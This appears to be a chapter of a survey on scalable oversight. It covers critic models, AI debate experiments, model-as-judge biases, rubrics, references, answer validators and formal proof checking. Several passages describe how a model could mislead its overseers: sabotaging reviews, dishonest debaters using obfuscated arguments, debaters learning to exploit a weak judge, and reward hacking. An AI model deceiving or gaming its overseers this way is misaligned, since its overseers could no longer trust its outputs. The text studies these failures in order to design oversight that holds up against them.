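### Is the person still needed?

Contractors working with CriticGPT covered serious problems about as completely as CriticGPT alone, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms. This help becomes less valuable as critics improve. If the critic in the worked example raised only 4 false flaws instead of 16, the judge would remove 3 of them but still discard 3 real ones. Leaving the judge out would then be better whenever a missed flaw did more harm than a false rejection.

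Jain and colleagues argue for keeping people involved because a capable model might sabotage its reviews, and because people have to decide what they value. People can also catch errors that a model misses. In Shi and colleagues' study, the unaided panel was right and Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions, so always picking the correct answer when either had it would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. But nobody knew in advance when to trust the people. Shi and colleagues tried many rules based on how confident the model and the people were, and even the best versions averaged 0.3 percentage points below whichever of the two was more accurate alone.

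## Does it help a judge to hear two models argue?

A judge who reads one critic's list of flaws may not be able to tell real flaws from invented ones. Debate adds an opponent who can answer the critic. Judges who read a debate usually choose more accurately than judges who read one model's defense of an assigned answer. There is much less evidence that debate helps judges do better than they would by accepting a capable model's own answer.

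### The game and the claim behind it

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that people cannot judge directly. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and both models improve by playing against each other. After training, developers can ask for an answer without holding a debate. The models may choose the same answer, although most later experiments assigned them opposite ones.

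The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a model trained to win should learn to be honest, because it would keep losing when opponents exposed its lies.

In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater picks the strongest objection to what the other has just said, so the debate follows a single line of argument to a claim the judge can check. The judge therefore doesn't have to weigh every advantage of both places.

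Irving and colleagues draw an analogy with complexity theory. Writing correct answers for a model to imitate corresponds to P, the class of problems that can be solved quickly. Judging the model's answers corresponds to NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Debate corresponds to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. PSPACE contains both P and NP and is probably much larger.

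For example, suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 10¹⁰⁰, which is too many for anyone to count. Bob thinks she is wrong, so she also has to state how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob says which. They split that half in the same way, and after about 333 rounds only one number is left. The judge then checks whether that number is prime, which is easy with a computer. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that for roughly this class of problems, the judge need only check a number of places in the transcript that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a fixed number of checks.

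These results assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge judges the final claim correctly. Irving and colleagues stress that the results are only analogies. They worry that a judge who already believes a falsehood may reject any argument against it.

In their first experiment, an honest program and a lying one each claimed that a picture showed a particular handwritten digit. They then took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that could not see the rest of the picture. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the debaters.

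### A debate about a hidden story

Most later experiments replaced the picture with a story that only the debaters can read. Many of the questions come from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension set that Bowman and colleagues also used. One is about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped several people. The correct answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters.

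Alice, who defends the correct answer, quotes the ship's warning that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. Bob replies that the masters must be bounty hunters, who typically want their captives unharmed. The same quotation fits both answers, so the judge cannot decide yet. Alice then says the story never mentions bounty hunters and quotes the ship again: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you."

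The judge can't check Alice's claim directly, because no quotation can prove that something is missing from a story. But Bob has read the story and could refute her by quoting a single line about bounty hunters. When he doesn't, the judge has good reason to believe her. A judge who heard only from Bob would have to think to ask for that line.

### Experiments with human judges

The arguments about the ship are adapted from a study that found no benefit from debate. An earlier study by the same group, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), also found none. In that study, 14 professional writers argued for assigned answers and picked supporting quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers, with access to the whole story. The quotations made them more accurate, but adding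 the arguments did not. The writers worked separately, so their arguments did not respond to each other.

The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a counter-argument to each side and gave 16 judges up to five minutes for each decision. Judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.8% for those who also read the arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments, which is not a significant difference. Because the judges in both studies could look things up in the story, the debaters had less to tell them.

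In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the whole story from the judges. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions and end the debate whenever they liked. For comparison, the group also held consultancies, in which one person argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time.

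In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of task with GPT-4 Turbo as the debater. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one that a model rated most persuasive. The table shows how often judges were right in both studies.

| Debaters | Judges | Debate | Assigned consultancy | Question only |
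|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | Models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Debates between people also took fewer rounds than consultancies (2.7 versus 4.0) and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Michael and colleagues added consultancy several months into the study and the participants changed over time.

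In the 2023 study, GPT-4 was too weak a debater to test the idea well. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did and often repeated itself. It was also bad at misleading judges. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. When people argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

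Khan and colleagues found that model judges of debates became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because the extra persuasiveness helped the debater with the correct answer more. In consultancies, model judges became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive. The debate result is encouraging for training, which would also make debaters more persuasive. But the debaters had learned through RLHF to be fairly honest, so they may have been worse at lying than a deceptive model would be.

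The result also depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell.

### When nothing is hidden from the judge

A supervisor of a very capable model may have all the relevant documents and still not understand them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated about 128 questions from each task, and the judges were mostly weaker models. On three tasks, only the debaters could read the source article. On the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

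Debate beat assigned consultancy on all nine tasks. When the judge could not see the article, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge. Giving the judge the article worked better still. When nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. On the text-only tasks, GPT-3.5 judged slightly better with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and the small model Gemma 7B did worse. Much of the benefit in the earlier experiments therefore probably came from debaters finding the right quotations, and less from their help with reasoning.

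### How the comparison decides the verdict

A judge who always agrees with the consultant is right only 50% of the time in assigned consultancy, but is as accurate as the model in open consultancy, where the model chooses which side to argue.

Suppose a model is right on 84 of 100 questions, as Gemini 1.5 Pro was on Kenton and colleagues' text-only tasks with no hidden article, and that debate leads the judge to the right answer 75% of the time, whether or not the model is right. A judge who always agrees with the consultant would be right 50% of the time in assigned consultancy and 84% of the time in open consultancy. A study would therefore report that debate improved accuracy by 25 percentage points if it compared debate with assigned consultancy, but lowered it by nine if it used open consultancy.

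Overall accuracy also doesn't show what the debate achieves. In this example, the agreeable judge accepts all 16 of the model's wrong answers, while the judge of the debate accepts only 4 but also rejects 21 right ones. Kenton and colleagues found a milder version of this trade-off when one debater defended the model's preferred answer. Judges were no more accurate overall, and often less accurate, than in open consultancy, but they noticed many more of the model's mistakes. Whether catching those mistakes is worth rejecting more right answers depends, as with critics, on how much harm each kind of error does.

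Michael and colleagues meant assigned consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which judges can't tell true answers from false ones and the model learns only to sound truthful. It tests how well judges cope with a model that is often trying to mislead them. Open consultancy is closer to ordinary use. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, a person often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

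Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used the harder comparison. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers scored judges separately on right and wrong solutions and averaged the two scores. If the first model is right 74% of the time, a judge that accepts every solution scores only 0.42 out of 1.

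Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points over open consultancy for three of the five pairs of debater and judge, and made no difference for the other two. In those three pairs, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones. The critics were better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked what the critics said. In the other two pairs, the critics were no better at this than the judges, and the judges tended to report the disagreement without checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a debate, developers could test whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

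### How much the back-and-forth adds

Irving and colleagues' theory depends on the debaters answering each other, but the experiments suggest that these replies add little. Elasky and colleagues found no measurable change when they removed the rebuttals, leaving something close to the single critiques in the previous section. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round of debate and three.

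*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate argument for each answer. On harder questions, judges were right 65.7% of the time with debate, 62.0% with double consultancy and 56.7% with a single consultant. On easier ones, the figures were 82.5%, 82.2% and 73.5%. Most of debate's gain over a single consultant therefore came from hearing both sides. The same may be true of the gain for Recchia and colleagues' participants who read arguments for both answers.

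The models may not need to compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two strong models worked together to settle their disagreement. In 10 of 12 conditions, weaker judges were more accurate with this method than with debate. Cooperation could be riskier than debate if both models made the same mistake or tried to mislead the judge.

### Judges who start with a false belief

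Judges in the hidden-story experiments had no opinion about the answer beforehand. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge statements about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the people in each began with a false belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Participants chose between two statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 for both, and chose again. Nothing was hidden from them, and there were no verified quotations.

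Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after an assigned consultancy. The rise is statistically significant and suggests that debate can correct false beliefs. But 53 of 92 people were right after the debate, which is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also started lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

Taking a majority vote among small groups who had read the same debate raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, but letting groups discuss the debate before deciding did not improve accuracy further.

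The study did not include open consultancy, but its results with model judges suggest that it would have been hard to beat. Five commercial models chose the right statement 85–93% of the time before reading any debate and with no belief supplied by the researchers. People would have done far better by accepting any of these models' answers than they did by judging a debate.

Debate had mixed effects on models acting as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not quite significant. The small model Gemma 3 4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. Adding a debate could therefore worsen the judgements of weak models that developers use as cheap substitutes for human judges.

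### Stronger debaters and training

Supervision has to keep working as the gap in skill between model and judge grows. According to Elasky and colleagues, a 2025 study by Engels and co-authors compared debate with three other oversight games, including one about finding hidden weaknesses in code. Debate succeeded most often at a given gap, but the success rate fell in all four games as the supervised system became stronger.

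Most of these experiments used models that had not been trained to debate, although Irving and colleagues proposed training them. Carro and colleagues summarise two attempts at such training from 2026. Wells and co-authors trained debaters with a weaker model as judge. The debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton and co-authors gave the first evidence that debate training leads to less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted) than standard training on a model judge's feedback. Preventing debaters from exploiting the judge remains an open problem.

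### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob can win only if he knows which half of the range Alice has miscounted. A real debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters can often exploit this, and called it the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to convince the judge that it is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the debater splits the range up to the square root in two and claims that neither part contains one.

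The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't say which without finding a factor. If the honest debater guesses and the dishonest one splits the chosen range again, the chance that the range still contains a factor can halve each round, falling below one in a million after 20 rounds. The judge then sees a narrow range that almost certainly contains no factor, so the dishonest debater appears to be right.

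Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work, because the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. They were more worried by debates between people about physics problems. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied. The debater keeps adding relevant-sounding claims that would probably be true if the answer were right, and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. With enough claims, some are false and together the claims support the wrong answer, but neither debater knows which ones are false.

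A judge can't reject every long argument, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them wrong, and the judge has time to check five at random. 95% of the time, the judge will miss the mistake and see only correct steps, as in a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few of them. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments of either kind.

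### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that the judge can check. If the prover can't find a bad estimate, the estimator wins.

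In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator could give each of the two claims a 50% probability. At least one of the claims is false, but a prover that doesn't know where the factor is can't reliably tell which estimate is too low. The dishonest argument therefore loses on average, even though nobody has found its flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only with a *stable* argument, meaning its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. Suppose an argument holds only if 100 independent steps are all true. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being true, the conclusion has about a 90% chance, but if each has a 99% chance, that drops to about 37%. An estimator could defeat this argument by slightly doubting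 every step, even if all of them were true.

A programmer could make an argument more stable by running many tests that each give some evidence that the code works, so that doubt about one test doesn't overturn the conclusion. It is unclear how many difficult questions can be argued this way. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step, which suggests that many correct arguments are too unstable. The protocol rejects these along with the false ones, so instability makes it less useful but does not let dishonest provers win.

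The proofs also assume that people can judge the smallest claims correctly and that training leads both models to play close to their best. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the researchers corrected it.

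## Can another model do the judging?

Many of the debate experiments used models as judges because people are slow and expensive, and evaluators do the same with ordinary outputs. A *model judge* is a language model that scores or compares outputs, as GPT-4.1 did with the medical answers in HealthBench. It can score thousands of answers overnight, and it may have more relevant knowledge than any person available. But model judges do worst on questions they could not answer themselves, which are the ones people most need help judging.

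### Comparing and scoring

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a user's request, two outputs and instructions, and replies with the label of the output it considers better. The instructions might include criteria such as how well each output follows the request, whether its facts are right, and whether it is too wordy.

Model judges can favour an output because of its position or its length. To correct for position, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. A judge that always picks the first output then scores exactly 50%, the same as guessing. Swapping the order does not correct for length, because each output is the same length in either position.

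The alternative is to show the judge one output at a time and ask for a score, for example out of 10. Scoring ten outputs this way takes ten calls to the model, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 90. But the scores depend on how strictly the judge uses the scale, and they don't show which of two outputs is better if both get an 8.

### Rubrics

A *rubric* breaks a score into a list of criteria, which the judge marks separately and then adds up. HealthBench uses rubrics that doctors wrote. The expert does the difficult part in advance, deciding what a good answer contains, and the model judge only has to check whether each item is there.

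Suppose someone asks what their father can take for a headache while he is on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. A doctor writes four criteria, and a model judge applies them to two answers.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests paracetamol | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Warns that ibuprofen and aspirin can cause bleeding | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Says to get urgent help if the headache is severe or follows a fall | 6 | 6 | 6 |
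| Suggests rest and water | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 17 | 16 |

Answer B also warns that taking paracetamol for several days can strengthen the effect of warfarin, so the father's clinic may need to check his blood. Many doctors would consider this more useful than advice to drink water, but the rubric's author didn't think of it, so it gets no points and B loses. When an answer improves on what the rubric's author would have written, the improvement raises its score only if it falls under a criterion the author listed. If developers use the total score as a reward in training, the model isn't rewarded for including the missing point.

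The rubric's author could add a criterion for other valuable information, worth up to five points. The model judge would then have to decide for itself what is valuable, which the rubric was meant to avoid.

Adding up points can also hide how the criteria depend on each other. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains critiques of philosophical and political arguments, rated from 0 to 1. One critique disputed the claim that approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they approve of, spares voters from thinking strategically. The main rater gave it 1.00 for both correctness and clarity, but only 0.50 for how central its target was to the argument and 0.67 for how well the attack succeeded. The average of these four scores is 0.79, but the rater's overall score was 0.35. That is close to the product of the last two scores (0.34),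 since a critique of a side issue can't weaken the argument much, however clear and correct it is.

### Giving the judge a reference

A judge that can't answer a question correctly can only grade responses on how plausible they look. In 2025 Michael Krumdick and co-authors found that model judges are poor at grading responses to questions they can't answer themselves, unless they have a good reference. A high average score can hide this weakness if the judge can answer most of the test questions.

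An experiment with a Polish legal exam fits this pattern. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber. The models did far worse on the multiple-choice part than the examining committee expected of a candidate. When another model graded the exam, its assessments differed substantially from the human examiners'.

Shi, Liu and colleagues measured how much a reference helped 11 openly available models judge outputs. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote most of the references. The table shows how often the judges picked the same output as people, averaged over five datasets.

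| What the judge received | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| No reference, basic instructions | 72.3% |
| No reference, improved instructions | 73.7% |
| A reference the judge wrote itself | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o's reference, same instructions as the row above | 74.0% |
| A reference, told to pick the more similar output | 77.7% |
| A reference, with detailed advice on how to use it | 79.1% |

The judges' own references helped very little, as one would expect from Krumdick's result, because a reference written by the judge gives it no new information. GPT-4o's references could supply missing knowledge, but the judges used them well only when the instructions explained how. Both studies indicate that a reference has to contain something the judge lacks, and the second indicates that the judge may also need instructions for using it.

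This kind of help isn't available for the strongest model, because there is no stronger model to write its references. GPT-4o did judge better when given high-quality references written by people, but relying on them means depending on human writers again, and faulty references cause the problems described earlier.

The detailed instructions also limit what the judge can reward. They describe the reference as effective and factually correct, and tell the judge to consider how closely each output matches it and to discourage content that goes beyond it. This is good advice when the reference is better than both outputs, but it means marking down an output that is better than the reference, much as BLEU would. A reference written by GPT-4o could therefore improve judgments of weak models' answers and worsen judgments of answers by models stronger than GPT-4o.

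The researchers also used such judges in training. Two small models first learned to imitate references written by DeepSeek-V3, then judged their own outputs against those references and trained on the verdicts. They scored about 5 points higher on one benchmark and 4 points higher on Arena-Hard than when they judged themselves without references. Arena-Hard uses a strong model as its judge, so the gain there may partly reflect what model judges tend to rate highly.

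### When may a model replace people?

Researchers who use a model judge usually report how often it agrees with people, but there is no accepted threshold for how much is enough. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical test of whether using the model is at least as good a choice as recruiting another annotator, a person who labels or rates texts for a study.

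1. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 examples.
2. The researchers set one person aside and check, example by example, whether the model or that person comes closer to the labels of the remaining people.
3. They repeat this for each person. Because a model is cheaper, the test allows it to do slightly worse than the person it is compared with.
4. The model passes if it holds up against at least half of the people.

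The same comparisons give a score called the average advantage probability, which is the chance that the model's label is at least as good as a randomly chosen annotator's. Unlike agreement with a majority vote, this score accounts for how much annotators disagree. On a subjective task where annotators often differ, a model shouldn't have to match the majority more often than they do.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models with four prompting methods on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and prompting method passed. This count is generous, since they tried up to 24 combinations on each dataset. Still, it shows that even models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, could replace people on many labelling tasks, provided that researchers first test the model and prompt they plan to use.

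The test treats the annotators as the standard, so it gives the wrong answer when they share a mistake. Suppose 20 of 100 answers cite a source that doesn't exist, and none of the three annotators looks the sources up. One model judge doesn't look them up either, but a second does and rejects all 20. Both judges agree with the annotators on the other 80 answers, so the test scores the first judge higher.

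The careless judge is as close to the group as any annotator on all 100 answers, so its average advantage probability is 100%. The careful judge gets 80%, because it disagrees with everyone on the 20 answers where it alone is right. It might still pass if the researchers make a large enough allowance for cost, but the test wrongly ranks it below the careless judge.

This matters more as models improve. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that human labels may no longer be a reliable standard in some settings. Calderon and colleagues describe versions of their test that compare the model with a single expert or give more weight to better annotators. These versions help if somebody knows which annotators are better, but they can't reveal an error that the model shares with the best available expert.

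### Judges that favour their own family

A model judge may prefer its own answers. *UQ* (Nie, Liu et al., 2025) had five models answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard exam questions, and then had models judge the answers without seeing the answer key. Gemini overrated its own answers far more than other models' answers, Claude overrated every model's answers, and OpenAI's models overrated both their own and each other's. More capable models were less biased, but still biased.

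A model judge can overrate the output of a similar model even when it doesn't recognise which model wrote it. Two models trained on similar text tend to learn the same misconceptions, so one is likely to accept the other's mistakes as correct. In 2025, Shashwat Goel and co-authors measured how often pairs of models make the same mistakes, after allowing for the overlap that their accuracy alone would produce. Model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The mistakes of more capable models were also more alike, so the common precaution of choosing a judge from a different company may offer less protection as models improve.

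Shared mistakes also make a second judge less useful. Suppose each of two judges wrongly approves a share p of flawed outputs, and an output passes only if both approve it. The share of flawed outputs that pass is

both approve = p² + c × p(1 − p)

Here c is the correlation between the judges' mistakes, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the judges always fail together. If p is 20% and the mistakes are independent, 4 of 100 flawed outputs pass both judges, so the second judge catches 16 of the 20 that the first one missed. If c is 0.75, 16 pass and the second judge catches only 4.

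Evaluators can estimate c only on outputs whose flaws they already know. They can't infer it from agreement between the judges, just as they can't infer that experts are right because they agree. When Shi, Liu and colleagues gave the judges a common reference, the judges' agreement with each other rose from 76.6% to 81.4%. Their accuracy rose too, but an error in the reference could have led all of them to the same wrong verdict.

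### Scoring answers to unsolved questions

Nie and colleagues built UQ to test models on questions that nobody has answered. They started with about three million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They kept those that were at least two years old, had no answers at all, and had enough views and votes to suggest that people cared. Models then removed questions that were unclear or looked too easy, and human reviewers chose the final 500. Most are about science and mathematics, but some ask, for example, for the title of a half-remembered science fiction novel.

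There is no key to score the answers against, so model judges screen them first and human experts check the ones that pass. The researchers call these judges validators, because they are meant to rule out wrong answers rather than to prove that an answer is right. The standard validator has three stages:

1. The model reads only the answer, works out what question it seems to address, and compares this with the real question.
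2. It looks for errors of fact, arithmetic and logic.
3. It judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

The validator repeats each check three times, and an answer moves on only if every check approves it.

The researchers tested validators on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, knowing which answers were right. The published percentages imply that 65 were right, and the table gives the counts calculated from those percentages.

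| Validator | Answers approved | Of these, correct | False approval rate | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple question | 445 | 59 | 89% | 21.6% |
| Five models, all must approve | 84 | 21 | 14% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 with three stages, both must approve | 40 | 16 | 6% | 85.4% |
| Reject every answer | 0 | 0 | 0% | 87.0% |

The best validator cut false approvals from 386 to 24, but only 40% of the answers it approved were correct, and it rejected 49 of the 65 correct ones. It was slightly less accurate overall than a validator that rejects everything, but unlike that one, it can help someone find correct answers. Making a validator stricter didn't reliably help. When the researchers increased the repetitions from three to five with o3 as the only judge, the share of approved answers that were correct fell from 31% to 26%.

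Nie and colleagues argue that models are better at checking hard answers than at producing them. Their example is o3, which answered about 20% of the exam questions correctly but judged other models' answers correctly about 65% of the time. Comparing these percentages makes checking look easier than it is, because random guessing gets half of yes-or-no verdicts right. If none of the other models did better than o3, rejecting all their answers would have been right at least 80% of the time. The study also found that the model that answered more questions correctly was not always the better judge. With simple prompts, o3 judged better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini had the higher score on the questions.

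Answers to unsolved questions are even harder to judge, because fewer of them are correct. If the best validator kept the same error rates but only 2% of the answers were correct, instead of 13%, only about 8% of the answers it approved would be correct.

The results from the real unsolved questions were in this range. The best model's answers passed the standard validator on 15% of the questions. Across all models, answers to 144 questions passed. Experts or the original askers were able to check 91 of these and confirmed answers to ten, six of them in mathematics. A common fault in the rest was citing a source that doesn't exist, which a validator could have caught by looking it up.

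Validators were also poor at ranking models. When six validators ranked five models on the exam questions, four of the five came first under at least one validator. Only the strongest validator's ranking matched the true one, and on unsolved questions nobody would know which ranking was correct. Nie and colleagues therefore rank models only by the number of answers that people have confirmed. Model judges still save experts a great deal of work, since without them the experts would have to read answers to all 500 questions to find the few correct ones.

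### Judging arguments and designing tests

Philosophical questions often lack an answer that experts could recognise, unlike unsolved questions in mathematics, so Cooper and colleagues ask judges to rate arguments instead of conclusions. People who disagree about whether an ethical theory is true can often agree that a particular objection to it is weak. Their dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 positions, on topics such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety.

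One example is an argument meant to derive a moral "ought" from plain facts. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". All three human raters gave this critique an overall score of 0.05 or less, because the premise only reports what someone believes. They gave at least 0.95 to a critique of the second premise, which introduces a moral claim because it implies that Aunt Dahlia is right about what people ought to do.

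Claude Opus 4 rated the bad critique 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. Its response mentioned that the premise describes a belief, but didn't apply this point and treated the example as a well-known fallacy. Worked examples made the model's reasoning more careful and prevented some mistakes of this kind. More capable models generally did better on the dataset, but extended reasoning didn't usually help.

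One measure scores a model by comparing its ranking of critiques of the same position with a person's ranking. For each pair the model puts in the wrong order, the penalty is the difference between the person's two scores. Reversing the two critiques about Aunt Dahlia would add 1.00 to the penalty, while reversing two critiques scored 0.35 and 0.30 would add only 0.05.

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so a model's score mostly measures how well it agrees with her. The researchers also picked some critiques because the best model judges disagreed about them, which makes the test harder for models than a random sample would be. But a judge could do well just by recognising the author's style, because long critiques by the researchers are almost always strong and those by models are more often weak.

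METR used this dataset in its evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. The dataset is probably also the basis of a task in METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents tests of public models on skills that matter for speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

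In another task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. A model judge would have to do something similar in a field with no references, since someone must decide what counts as good work before it can be measured. Press accounts of the result differ. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that none was good enough for METR to use, but quotes METR's rating of Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar".

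The second account is more informative because it gives METR's own ratings. Researchers might not adopt a design that is nearly good enough, so the ratings are compatible with METR using none of the designs. But they don't support the claim that the designs were worthless, and they show clear progress within a year. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it's hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

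## Which checks need no opinion about quality?

The methods described so far rely on a person or a model to decide how good an output is, so they miss errors that the judge can't see. Some checks don't need that decision. A computer can check whether a proof is valid or a program gives the right result, and if two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. These checks still work when an output is better than anything its evaluators could have written, but each covers only part of what makes an output good.

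### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof assistant such as Lean needs both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by a fixed rule. Lean rejects a proof with even one invalid step, regardless of who wrote it or whether anyone understands it. Software could certify a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis this way, if one were found.

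A recent result about matrices, which are tables of numbers, shows what work remains for people. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices the ordinary way takes about n³ operations. Faster methods exist, and the *exponent of matrix multiplication* is the lowest power of n that any method can get arbitrarily close to. Many researchers expected it to be 2. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI claimed that it is exactly 9/4 and released an AI-written proof. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the manuscript is 111 pages long and depends on other new manuscripts, so specialists will need time to follow it.

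Readers need only the short file that states the theorem to know what the formal proof establishes. The file defines a program as a series of additions, subtractions and multiplications on inputs and constants, and counts each operation as one step. Every output must equal the corresponding entry of the matrix product as an exact algebraic identity. The exponent is the lowest growth rate that the number of steps in such programs can approach. The tool Comparator can check that the formal proof establishes exactly this statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

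Each of these definitions matters. If the file required the right answer for only one pair of matrices, a program could store that answer without doing any arithmetic. Lean would accept a valid proof about such programs, but the theorem would not be about the real problem. An impossible assumption can also make a theorem useless. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number above 2 is divisible by 1,000, because there are no even primes above 2. The kernel can't detect either mistake because it has no access to what the mathematicians meant, so someone has to read the statement.

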